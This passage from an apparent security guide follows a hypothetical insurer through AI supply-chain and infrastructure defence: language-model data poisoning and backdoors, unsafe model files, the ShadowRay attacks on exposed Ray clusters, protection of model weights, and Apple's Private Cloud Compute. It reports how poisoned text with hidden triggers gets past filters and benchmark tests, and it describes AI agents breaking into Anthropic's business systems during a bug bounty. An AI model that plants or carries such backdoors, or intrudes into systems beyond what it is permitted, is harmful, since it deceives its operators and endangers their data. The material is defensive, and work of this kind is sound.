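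Filtering is the step most likely to catch this document, because its random tokens look nothing like normal writing. A filter that scores how predictable each passage is would probably flag it. Rewriting the data with another model also works well on this sort of poison. When Graf and colleagues tried this, similar garbled text survived in only 1.2% of documents.

Better-written poison is harder to filter out. In the same test, 65.3% of false claims in ordinary prose survived. The most effective documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues stated the backdoor's rule in plain text, as if describing a routine software change. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the code samples from one poisoning service, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, almost the same as for genuine code (95.0%).

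Fine-tuning data is no easier to filter. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones, and most of the detector set-ups they tested found none. Draganov and colleagues gave a filtering model an exact description of their attack, but the model still failed to stop it. The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

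They also advise adding clean data to outnumber the poison, provided there isn't much poison. But in the fine-tuning experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later, a hundred times more clean data made little difference when the poison was spread throughout the set. Training on clean data after the poison did weaken the backdoor, so the order matters. Dilution should still help against the hidden attitudes that Draganov and colleagues planted, because their effect depended on the percentage of poisoned data.

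Testing before release is the last chance to catch the document's effects, but ordinary tests are unlikely to find them. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. The agencies suggest that an abrupt change in a model's performance may point to an attack, but a backdoor changes nothing until someone uses the trigger. Testing for a particular trigger is easy once somebody knows what it is. Draganov and colleagues had some success with audits that question a model at length about its preferences, though less when a password controlled the hidden behaviour.

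The source list or the filter would therefore most likely stop the forum post. The hashes, signatures and stored versions would not stop it, but they help when a handler reports that the claims assistant has started writing nonsense. The security team can search the stored data for the phrase that triggered the nonsense, find out where the text came from and who approved it, and list every model trained on it. The team can then retrain from the last clean version. Without those records, it might have to throw away the whole dataset.

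### Checking a downloaded model

The insurer started from a model downloaded from a public hub, so its system also depended on data that someone else had collected. The NSA and its partners recommend asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. Because this certification covers only known compromises, a developer who had missed 250 poisoned documents could sign it in good faith.

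The model file itself can be a more immediate danger. Developers have long shared models in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions. Just loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's program with whatever access the machine has.

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this by holding only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, so the loader has nothing to execute. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now restricts by default what a pickle file can do. Neither measure covers the Python scripts that come with some models. The insurer should either review those scripts like any other outside software or refuse to run them. If a model exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it to Safetensors on a machine with no credentials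 and no network connection.

Model signing protects model files on their way from the developer to the server. The developer's tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, offers a signing tool that can use the same keyless method as cosign. Before loading the model, the insurer checks that the signature names the expected developer and that every hash matches. Converting a file changes its hash, so the insurer has to check the developer's signature before converting the file and then sign the result itself.

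A valid signature doesn't show whether a model has hidden behaviour, because the signing tool processes only the file's bytes and never runs the model. A backdoor is part of the weights stored in that file. Souly and colleagues could have signed all 72 of their models, and every signature would have been valid. The attacker behind LiteLLM's signed but malicious October release had to take over the supplier's pipeline, but an honest developer with a secure pipeline can still sign a backdoored model after training on poisoned text.

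An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model and its version, the datasets, the training software and their hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets. If researchers later announce that a dataset was compromised, the insurer can search these lists for the affected models, although the lists can't detect poisoning themselves. The insurer can fully list its own ten years of claims, but many developers don't reveal what they trained on, so it may have to enter the base model's training data as "unknown".

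Because developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. Whatever triggers the backdoor, the agent still has to issue a command, and a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a human reviewer can stop it there.

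## Exposed Ray clusters: securing AI compute and model servers

A company that checks every training document and model file can still lose them all if strangers can run programs on its training machines. Since at least September 2023, attackers have run programs on clusters that use Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI work across many computers. They rarely had to bypass any security, because Ray ran jobs for anyone who could connect to it and the clusters' owners had left them open to the internet.

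### Why Ray had no login

Large training jobs don't fit on one machine, so Ray splits the work of ordinary Python code across several machines and collects the results. A head node receives each job and schedules its parts on worker nodes, many of which have GPUs (the accelerators that do most of the calculation in AI). Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

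If the insurer fine-tuned its claims model with Ray, its data scientists could submit the training script through the Jobs API, which shares a network port with Ray's dashboard and exists to run the code it receives. Ray's *Security* documentation explains that the framework does not distinguish between a training experiment and a malware installation. Ray's components also exchange Python objects in a pickle format, so they have the same weakness as pickle model files.

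Ray's developers left security to the surrounding network. A firewall was supposed to keep outsiders out, and anyone inside it could use Ray. This is traditional perimeter security on a smaller scale, and it suited researchers, who could start a cluster without setting up accounts. Open-source Ray had no built-in login until November 2025.

### The two ShadowRay campaigns

In March 2024 Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters containing thousands of machines. The oldest trace was a remote command session from 5 September 2023. The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency, on machines that could cost as much as $858,480 a year to rent. Oligo, which sells security software, valued the potentially compromised hardware at almost a billion dollars, a figure that doesn't measure the owners' losses.

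The clusters also exposed production database passwords, SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some held tokens for Hugging Face, a public model hub, that a thief could use to replace a company's published models. The job histories show that attackers copied password hashes. For most of the other secrets, Oligo Security showed only that an attacker could have read them. Owners would have to replace them either way.

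Two days after the report, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 exposed Ray dashboards worldwide. A cluster has one dashboard but can have hundreds of machines, which helps reconcile this count with the report. Some owners may also have closed their dashboards after reading the news.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo, describes a different group that was attacking Ray clusters in November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Besides mining cryptocurrency, the group stole database credentials, used victims' machines to search for more exposed clusters, and ran a tool for knocking websites offline. One server gave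 access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets, although the report doesn't establish that anyone copied it.

Taking down the attackers' accounts barely slowed them. On 5 November, GitLab removed the repository that supplied their malware, and by 10 November the attackers had a new one on GitHub. GitHub blocked it on 17 November, and they opened another account within two hours. The campaign was still running when Oligo published its report the next day.

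The report's most quoted figure, more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, calls for some caution. The report also gives the figure as "over 200,000" and describes a tenfold increase, although its starting point of a few thousand implies a much larger one. The count includes honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. Exposure probably grew a lot, but the number of real clusters that attackers could have taken over is unknown.

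### Vulnerability or intended behaviour?

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four of them and disputed the fifth, the missing access check on the Jobs API. This flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The catalogue labels it "disputed" without ruling on who is right. Many vulnerability scanners skip disputed entries, so a company could scan its Ray cluster and get no warning about the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a record in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, still had the label in August 2026.

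Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run submitted code, and that its documentation told users to keep clusters on a controlled network. It put off access checks to a later version because adding them would be complicated and might break existing programs. The campaigns partly support Anyscale's argument, since the attackers came in over the internet and a correctly configured firewall would have stopped them. Calling the behaviour a vulnerability can also mislead users into expecting a patch, but a company that installed every new version of Ray on release day would have stayed exposed throughout both campaigns.

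But Ray's own instructions undermined the precaution Anyscale was relying on. Oligo Security found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers, encouraged users to open the dashboard on every network the machine was connected to. Anyscale's paid clusters already required authentication, according to the company's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, which also introduced a free tool for checking whether a cluster is exposed.

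A separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, is stronger evidence against relying on network restrictions alone. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own laptops, where the dashboard could be closed to every other machine. A malicious web page or advertisement could still submit a job through the developer's browser, which ran on the same laptop. Ray tried to block browsers by checking how each request identified itself, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that identification. The attack also required tricking the browser into treating the attacker's site and the local dashboard as the same site. Writing on Anyscale's behalf, Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a secret token would have stopped the attack because the page could neither read nor guess it.

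Anyscale added such tokens in November 2025, in version 2.52.0. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security. Users still had to turn it on, so the security firm VulnCheck registered the default setting as a new vulnerability in the CVE catalogue. The catalogue's managers withdrew the entry after six days. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), in the US government's vulnerability database, they did so because the setting was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model, and because the entry conflicted with the existing one. By the first reason, a developer can keep a dangerous default out of the catalogue by documenting it as intended, so the withdrawal is little evidence that the default is safe.

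The researchers were right that authentication should be on by default, and Anyscale has since mostly adopted their position. According to Ray's token documentation, version 2.59 turned authentication on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 extends this to all others. But a login can't replace isolation, as the maintainers argued, because anyone who steals a cluster's token can run anything on that cluster. All of the cluster's machines and users share this one token, which never expires and is sent unencrypted unless the owner adds encryption.

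### What CISA has listed as exploited

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. On 17 August 2026, it added the browser flaw in Ray and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. That entry does not cover the flaw behind ShadowRay. In August 2025, seventeen months after Oligo's first report, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* had no entry for Ray. CISA normally lists only flaws with a clear remedy, which may explain the gap. A security team that used the catalogue as its list of things to fix would have missed both campaigns.

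Several other products that companies use to build or run AI have since joined Ray. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) gives the date for MLflow, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers the 2 September additions. A vulnerability list by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives the date for the newest Langflow entry, and The Hacker News (2026) gives the date for MONAI Label.

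| Product | What companies use it for | When CISA added it |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI applications and agents | By August 2025, with another flaw on 4 August 2026 |
| Ray | Running AI jobs across many machines | 17 August 2026 |
| MLflow | Recording experiments and storing models | 19 August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Routing requests to many models | 2 September 2026 |
| Kestra | Running data and software workflows | 2 September 2026 |
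| Starlette | Building web services in Python, including AI servers | 2 September 2026 |
| MONAI Label | Labelling medical images with the help of models | 23 November 2026 |

Kestra and Starlette are general-purpose tools, so the table partly reflects how much ordinary software is in AI systems. The Hacker News reports that AI agents exploited the MONAI Label flaw as a zero-day, meaning before a fix was available.

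The MLflow flaw described in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) lets an attacker make the MLflow server send requests to internal addresses and extract secrets. A cloud machine can often fetch its own credentials from such an address. Because the requests come from a trusted server, internal systems that rely on the network for protection are exposed even behind a firewall. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes similar attacks to ShadowRay on other exposed AI systems. The attackers exploited LiteLLM gateways, harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

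Ray's developers had fixed the browser flaw nearly nine months before CISA listed it, so the three-day wait that would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases would have done no harm here. Lock files are more of a problem because, besides keeping out malicious new versions, they keep vulnerable old ones in place. Saglam advises users to look for old copies of Ray in lock files, container images and long-running notebooks. The insurer needs someone to update its lock files on a schedule.

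### Model servers and shared accelerators

In August 2025, researchers at Wiz described a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton model server that let an outsider take it over without logging in. For speed, Triton's components passed data through a block of shared memory with a secret name. An oversized request produced an error message containing that name, which the attacker could then use to access the memory through a public feature of the server. From there, the attacker could steal the model or change its answers. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07. Before the fix, a server that only the gateway could reach would have been much harder to attack.

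Companies that rent accelerators also depend on whatever separates them from the provider's other customers. Often this is a container, which adds little overhead because all the containers on a machine share its operating system. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects them to the GPUs. In July 2025 Wiz found that the toolkit ran a set-up step with full control of the machine while accepting settings from the customer's container. A customer could exploit those settings with a three-line container file to run their own code outside the container and reach the data and models of everyone else on that machine. NVIDIA fixed this too, in version 1.17.8. Wiz demonstrated both attacks itself and didn't report any by criminals, so there is stronger evidence that these layers can fail than that they often do.

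### A safer cluster for the insurer

The insurer should first take every management interface off the public internet, including Ray's dashboard, MLflow and the model server's controls. Data scientists can reach them through an encrypted tunnel or a proxy that checks their identity. Someone should then test from outside the network that the interfaces are unreachable, because a single cloud setting can reopen a port without anyone noticing.

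Authentication inside the cluster matters because an intruder may arrive through a neighbouring system such as MLflow. Ray's shared token is a reasonable minimum if the network is encrypted. On Kubernetes, the insurer can improve on this by granting individual accounts access to a particular cluster, as Ray's documentation describes. The security team can then revoke one person's access without changing everyone's token.

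Ray doesn't isolate jobs within a cluster, and its developers advise using separate clusters for work that must be kept apart. For the insurer, that probably means three networks. The experiment network can download public packages and models but holds no real claims. The training network holds the claims and accepts only code that a colleague has reviewed. The serving network accepts only signed models and only requests that come from the gateway. If a data scientist tries out a malicious package on the experiment network, they lose an afternoon's experiments, but the package can't reach the ten years of claims.

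Outbound traffic needs a short list of permitted destinations, and ShadowRay shows how carefully the insurer has to choose them. The miners used the same port and encryption as ordinary web browsing, so blocking unusual ports would not have stopped them. Many companies would permit GitHub and GitLab, from which the attackers fetched their programs. In the first campaign, compromised machines also announced themselves through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, which many firewalls leave open. The training network should therefore get its packages from an internal copy that the insurer controls, and use a DNS server that answers only for approved names. (Limits on the volume of outgoing data, which protect large model weights, are a separate measure.)

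If the insurer rents machines, it should ask how the provider isolates its workloads from those of other customers. A virtual machine, which has its own operating system, is a stronger barrier than a container, and a whole physical machine is stronger still. Encrypted accelerator memory can add protection against the provider. The provider should also reinstall the firmware, the software stored on the devices, before passing a machine to the next customer. Drivers and the container toolkit should be patched on the same schedule as the operating system, although data scientists often keep them at an old version so that experiments stay reproducible.

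Finally, the security team needs alerts on unusual accelerator use that don't depend on Ray. On one compromised machine, Lumelsky and Elbaz found 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle. The attackers also took only about 60% of a cluster's processors, so an alarm set at 90% might never have gone off. A better test compares GPU driver readings with the list of approved jobs and flags any busy GPU that no approved job accounts for. This still misses an attacker who hides inside an approved job.

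Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of its AI platform that does some of this work by automatically applying network isolation, authentication and access controls to every new Ray cluster. For a company without Ray specialists, such defaults are probably safer than a long set of instructions, since many users missed the instructions Ray already had.

### What it costs

Separate clusters waste some hardware. Suppose the insurer trains on 16 GPUs at night and experiments on 8 during the day. A shared pool of 16 could handle both, while separate clusters would need 24, which is 50% more. The insurer could move whole machines between the clusters each morning and evening, but would have to wipe them every time.

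Patching also takes machines out of service. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, at $3 to $4 an hour, so four hours of maintenance on a machine with eight of them wastes about $100 to $130 of computing. If the machine is one of 64 running a training job in step, the whole job may have to stop, raising the cost to between $6,000 and $8,000. Saving the job's progress first and patching between runs avoids most of this cost but leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

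Encryption adds some processing time to every message, which matters most for jobs that exchange many small messages. Firewalls between the machines of a single training job would slow it even more, because those machines exchange data constantly. It makes more sense to put the checks at the edge of each cluster and accept that an intruder who gets into one machine may get access to the whole job. This risk is another reason to keep clusters small and give each one access only to the data it needs.

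For researchers, the main drawback is delay. With authentication on, a worker without the right token can't join the cluster, and according to Ray's documentation, monitoring tools need the token too. A data scientist who wants a new package on the training network has to wait for approval. If that takes a week, people will find ways around it, perhaps by copying real claims to the experiment network, so the insurer should treat slow approvals as a security problem. Closing the public dashboard causes far less delay than any of these measures, since connecting through a tunnel takes one extra command.

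## Anthropic's protections for model weights: preventing theft

An intruder who gets into a training cluster still has to copy the model out, which takes a long time for the largest models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made use of this delay when it introduced new protections for its weights in May 2025. Its main concern was that a thief could spend months questioning a stolen model about topics such as how to make a biological weapon.

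### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by skills and resources, and matched each class to a security level (SL).

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
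| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The researchers identified 38 kinds of attack, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and recommended preliminary measures for each security level, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. These are expert judgements, so a developer that adopts every measure for SL4 still can't be sure of keeping out a state agency.

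RAND has since applied the same method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind progress in AI. A developer can lock weights up in one place, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 kinds of attack on them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some insights.

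Other work concentrates on SL5, the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns it into 43 controls that add to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The first version covers buildings, hardware and staff, which developers have to plan years ahead, and the target date is 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI will increasingly help attackers who have few resources of their own. If that's right, the middle levels may become harder to reach even if a developer's defences stay the same.

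### The attackers Anthropic left out

Anthropic's standard is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which belongs to a different scale from RAND's. The company first applied it to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed this much protection, though it had not established that it did. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

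"Most attackers" covers activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, many of the company's own employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups that have similar resources and can build new attacks from unknown flaws.

Anthropic's reason is that the model should not add much to the harm these groups can already do. This is reasonable for weapons, since a government with its own weapons laboratories may not need a chatbot's help. It's weaker for a government's other possible uses of the weights, such as hacking or catching up with American developers. A government could also lose its copy to one of the groups Anthropic does want to keep out.

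The standard also excludes insiders Anthropic calls "sophisticated", meaning those who have permanent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify. Anthropic promises strong controls against "basic" insiders, who have no such access. The standard is therefore roughly RAND's SL3 without protection against the insiders best placed to steal the model. Anthropic's controls still hinder these insiders, and the company said it would strengthen them.

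These details date from May 2025, when Anthropic said it might change the measures, or turn them off for a model that proved not to need them. It has since released much more capable models, and their protections may well be different.

### Approvals, restricted software and code review

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One of them, two-party control, requires an employee who needs access to weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment. The access expires automatically. A single stolen account is no longer enough to gain access, and every request leaves a record that the security team can compare with later activity.

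LiteLLM's two-person rule did not stop an attacker who held two engineers' tokens. A physical key makes that attack much harder to carry out remotely. It doesn't help if an attacker can switch the rule off with a stolen administrator account, so the approval system's administrators need at least as much supervision as its users. The second person also has to read each request, which is less likely if dozens arrive every day.

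Two-party control applies to employees, but the model server reads the weights constantly without anyone's approval, so an attacker who takes over the server doesn't need approval either. Encrypting the stored file won't stop this attack because the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, although specialized hardware can protect them during use.

Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on company laptops, a control known as allowlisting. The company says this stops less sophisticated malware, which seems fair. The malicious LiteLLM code ran inside Python, which most developers' allowlists have to permit, so an allowlist that covers only program files would probably not have blocked it.

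Anthropic also applies stricter rules to changes to the code around the weights. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, some changes need extra reviewers, and designated teams own the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

Most of the public evidence that these protections work comes from Anthropic. Outside auditors examined an early design and suggested improvements. The company said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and a patient attacker would look for those exceptions.

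### Slowing the copy down

Anthropic describes most of these measures as established good practice and one as more specific to model weights. That measure limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights, so a large model would take longer to steal.

The time *t* in seconds needed to copy a model is

t = 8S / B

where *S* is the model's size in bytes and *B* is the outgoing rate in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, which takes 8,000 seconds at one gigabit per second and 800,000 seconds at ten megabits per second.

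| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| The same model, compressed to four bits per weight | 35 gigabytes | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| An adapter | 200 megabytes | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |

During those nine days the security team has to notice the transfer, decide that it isn't legitimate and cut it off. A sensible thief will make this difficult by splitting the copy across many connections or disguising it as a backup. The team therefore needs a running total of what each machine has sent over weeks, as well as alarms for sudden peaks. A thief who uses a tenth of the permitted rate needs 93 days to copy the terabyte, but may not stand out on any single day. Stopping a copy late is still worthwhile,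 because a model missing a third of its layers is not much use.

It makes sense to base the limit on how quickly the team responds to alerts. If nobody at the insurer checks alerts between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, they go unread for 62 hours. To keep a 140-gigabyte model from leaving in that time, the insurer would have to limit outgoing traffic to about 5 megabits per second.

Compression weakens the control. Engineers routinely store each weight in fewer bits to save memory, usually losing some accuracy, and a thief who can run programs next to the weights can do the same before sending them. The insurer's limit then has to fall to 1.25 megabits per second. The control is weaker still if a company trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that some companies train instead of changing the whole model. The adapter can hold everything the company added, so a thief who targets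 an insurer with one needs only the adapter, because the original model is free to download.

A low limit on outbound data can work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A thousand people receiving 50 tokens a second each, at about four bytes a token, generate 1.6 megabits per second before formatting and encryption. A million people generate 1.6 gigabits per second, and a limit high enough to allow that would also let a terabyte out in under an hour and a half. A large developer therefore needs a separate limit for each small group of machines. It also has to send weights to new data centres at full speed occasionally, and the approved route needs guarding as carefully as the weights.

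In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary." It expected them to become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would struggle to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. Setting them up had already forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other problems. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

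### Cathedral's way in

In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded the startup, and it was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Washington Post reporting. The agents exploited flaws in sales and administration software that Anthropic and other companies use. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack conversations about advanced models.

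Cathedral says the agents needed less than 12 hours. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Both can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful attempt.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree more seriously about what it meant. In a draft report, Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced companies. Anthropic replied that the agents had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and had not touched model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the minimum, as good research practice requires.

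Each company has something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells defences against this kind of attack and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. In his view, outside applications that connect to company systems are a problem for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

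The intrusion is mildly good news for the security of the weights, because nobody has reported that an intruder in the sales software went on to reach the model. But it was a weak test of the controls around the weights, since no public account describes the agents attacking those controls from the inside. It does show how little those controls protect anything else. Slack conversations about advanced models may contain the insights that RAND worries about, and salary records could help a spy choose which employee to bribe.

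Anthropic's response time matters too. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes the company as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access "the same day". A same-day response would stop the theft of a terabyte at 10 megabits per second, which would take about nine days, but it could come too late at a gigabit per second, when the transfer would take just over two hours.

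### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference room television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes the allegations. According to the complaint, cameras recorded Alfozan about half a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one after the discovery, and the FBI says the new camera filmed him checking behind the television. He had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

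Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is set for 20 January 2027 and that prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. Prosecutors have pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. They also say the Saudi government first paid for his wife's and son's one-way tickets out of the US, and that a member of the Saudi military later booked them on another flight. His lawyer says this man is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

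On 24 November a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors objected that he might flee and that their investigation was not over.

OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Controls on weights would not have stopped the recorder, whoever planted it, because an hour of compressed speech takes up roughly 10 megabytes and somebody can carry the recorder out in a pocket. Anthropic's list of threats does include surveillance devices planted in offices. The useful controls against these are physical, such as locked rooms, regular searches and televisions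 with their USB ports blocked. Most employees look up meeting rooms, so those lookups are a poor warning sign by themselves, but they become useful when investigators can compare them with door and camera records.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't necessarily need its weights. They can send it thousands of questions, save the answers and fine-tune another model to produce similar ones. Developers do this openly with their own models to make cheaper versions, and call it distillation. The new model has different weights, and it may be poor at anything the questions didn't cover. But that may not matter to a rival who only wants it for a narrow job, such as assessing insurance claims.

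Controls on stored weights cannot stop someone from collecting a model's answers, because the developer built the service to send those answers to users. Fifty thousand answers of 500 tokens each come to about 100 megabytes of text, which would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second limit in 80 seconds and cost $250 at $10 per million tokens.

A developer can make copying slower and easier to detect. It can verify who its customers are, cap each account's use, and look for accounts whose questions cover a subject more systematically than any real user's would. It can also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, which is particularly useful for training a copy. But a determined copier can spread the questions over many accounts, and strict caps annoy the best customers first, so these measures will probably reduce copying without ending it.

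The insurer is in a better position, since only its own staff can query the claims model. The request limits at its gateway should be enough if the security team investigates anyone who keeps hitting them. If the insurer later opens the model to the public, it should assume that competitors will be able to imitate the model.

### What a company with one model needs

The people most likely to steal the insurer's model weights are criminals and employees leaving for a competitor. Any customer details the model memorised are also in the claims database, in a form that is much easier to use, so the database deserves stronger protection than the weights.

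Two-person approval is still worth having because it adds little work when requests are rare. Data scientists can train and test the model without downloading it, and the insurer can require a second signature for each export. The insurer also needs to delete old copies on laptops and in forgotten storage folders, since the approval rule doesn't cover them.

Bandwidth limits are less suitable because the model is small and probably sits in rented cloud storage. A thief with the cloud password may be able to copy it to another account at the same provider without the data crossing the insurer's network. A better control is to configure the storage to reject requests from outside accounts and raise an alarm whenever anything except the model server reads the weights. This works equally well for an adapter that would take only three minutes to send.

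Like nearly every other company, the insurer also has the problem that Cathedral exploited. Somebody should list the outside applications that can read its email, chat and personnel records, disconnect the unused ones and reduce the permissions of the rest.

A leading laboratory needs much more, including bandwidth limits on every cluster, searches of its meeting rooms and a plan for defending against the state agencies that ASL-3 left out. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. An insurer with 2,000 employees would need 104 people in such roles to match that share, which is hard to justify to protect a single claims model.

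## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: protecting data and models while they are in use

Disk encryption protects the insurer's model until the model server loads it, and an encrypted connection protects a handler's question until it reaches that server. Both are then in memory as unencrypted numbers, because the server has to multiply the numbers in the question by those in the model. Anyone who controls the machine's operating system or its hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, can normally read them. On a rented machine, that includes the provider's administrators.

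Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it as too immature for AI models at the scale and speed they need. The practical alternative is confidential computing, which runs the work in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's operator should not be able to read. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. In 2024 Apple applied these ideas to whole servers.

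### How a request reaches Apple's servers

Apple's devices run small AI models locally and send harder requests to the company's cloud. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that in an ordinary cloud service, equipment that decrypts incoming traffic may log thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot it. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage may also copy customers' data. Apple wanted a design that prevented staff from doing either, even by accident.

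A request from an iPhone goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks for available servers through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential proves that the phone may use the service without identifying its owner.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads the work across servers, offers a small selection of them. It doesn't know who is asking, so an attacker who controls one server can't use it to steer a chosen person's requests there.
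3. The phone checks each server's attestation, which contains cryptographic fingerprints of all the software on the machine. It compares them with a public log of Apple's releases, to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't remove any unnoticed. If a server's fingerprints aren't in the log, the phone sends it nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. The load balancer never has the key.
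5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also picks a new random key for its data disk at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

The servers have no remote login for staff, no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. Only a fixed set of measurements and error reports can leave them. These limits presumably make outages harder to fix, since engineers can't log in to see what went wrong.

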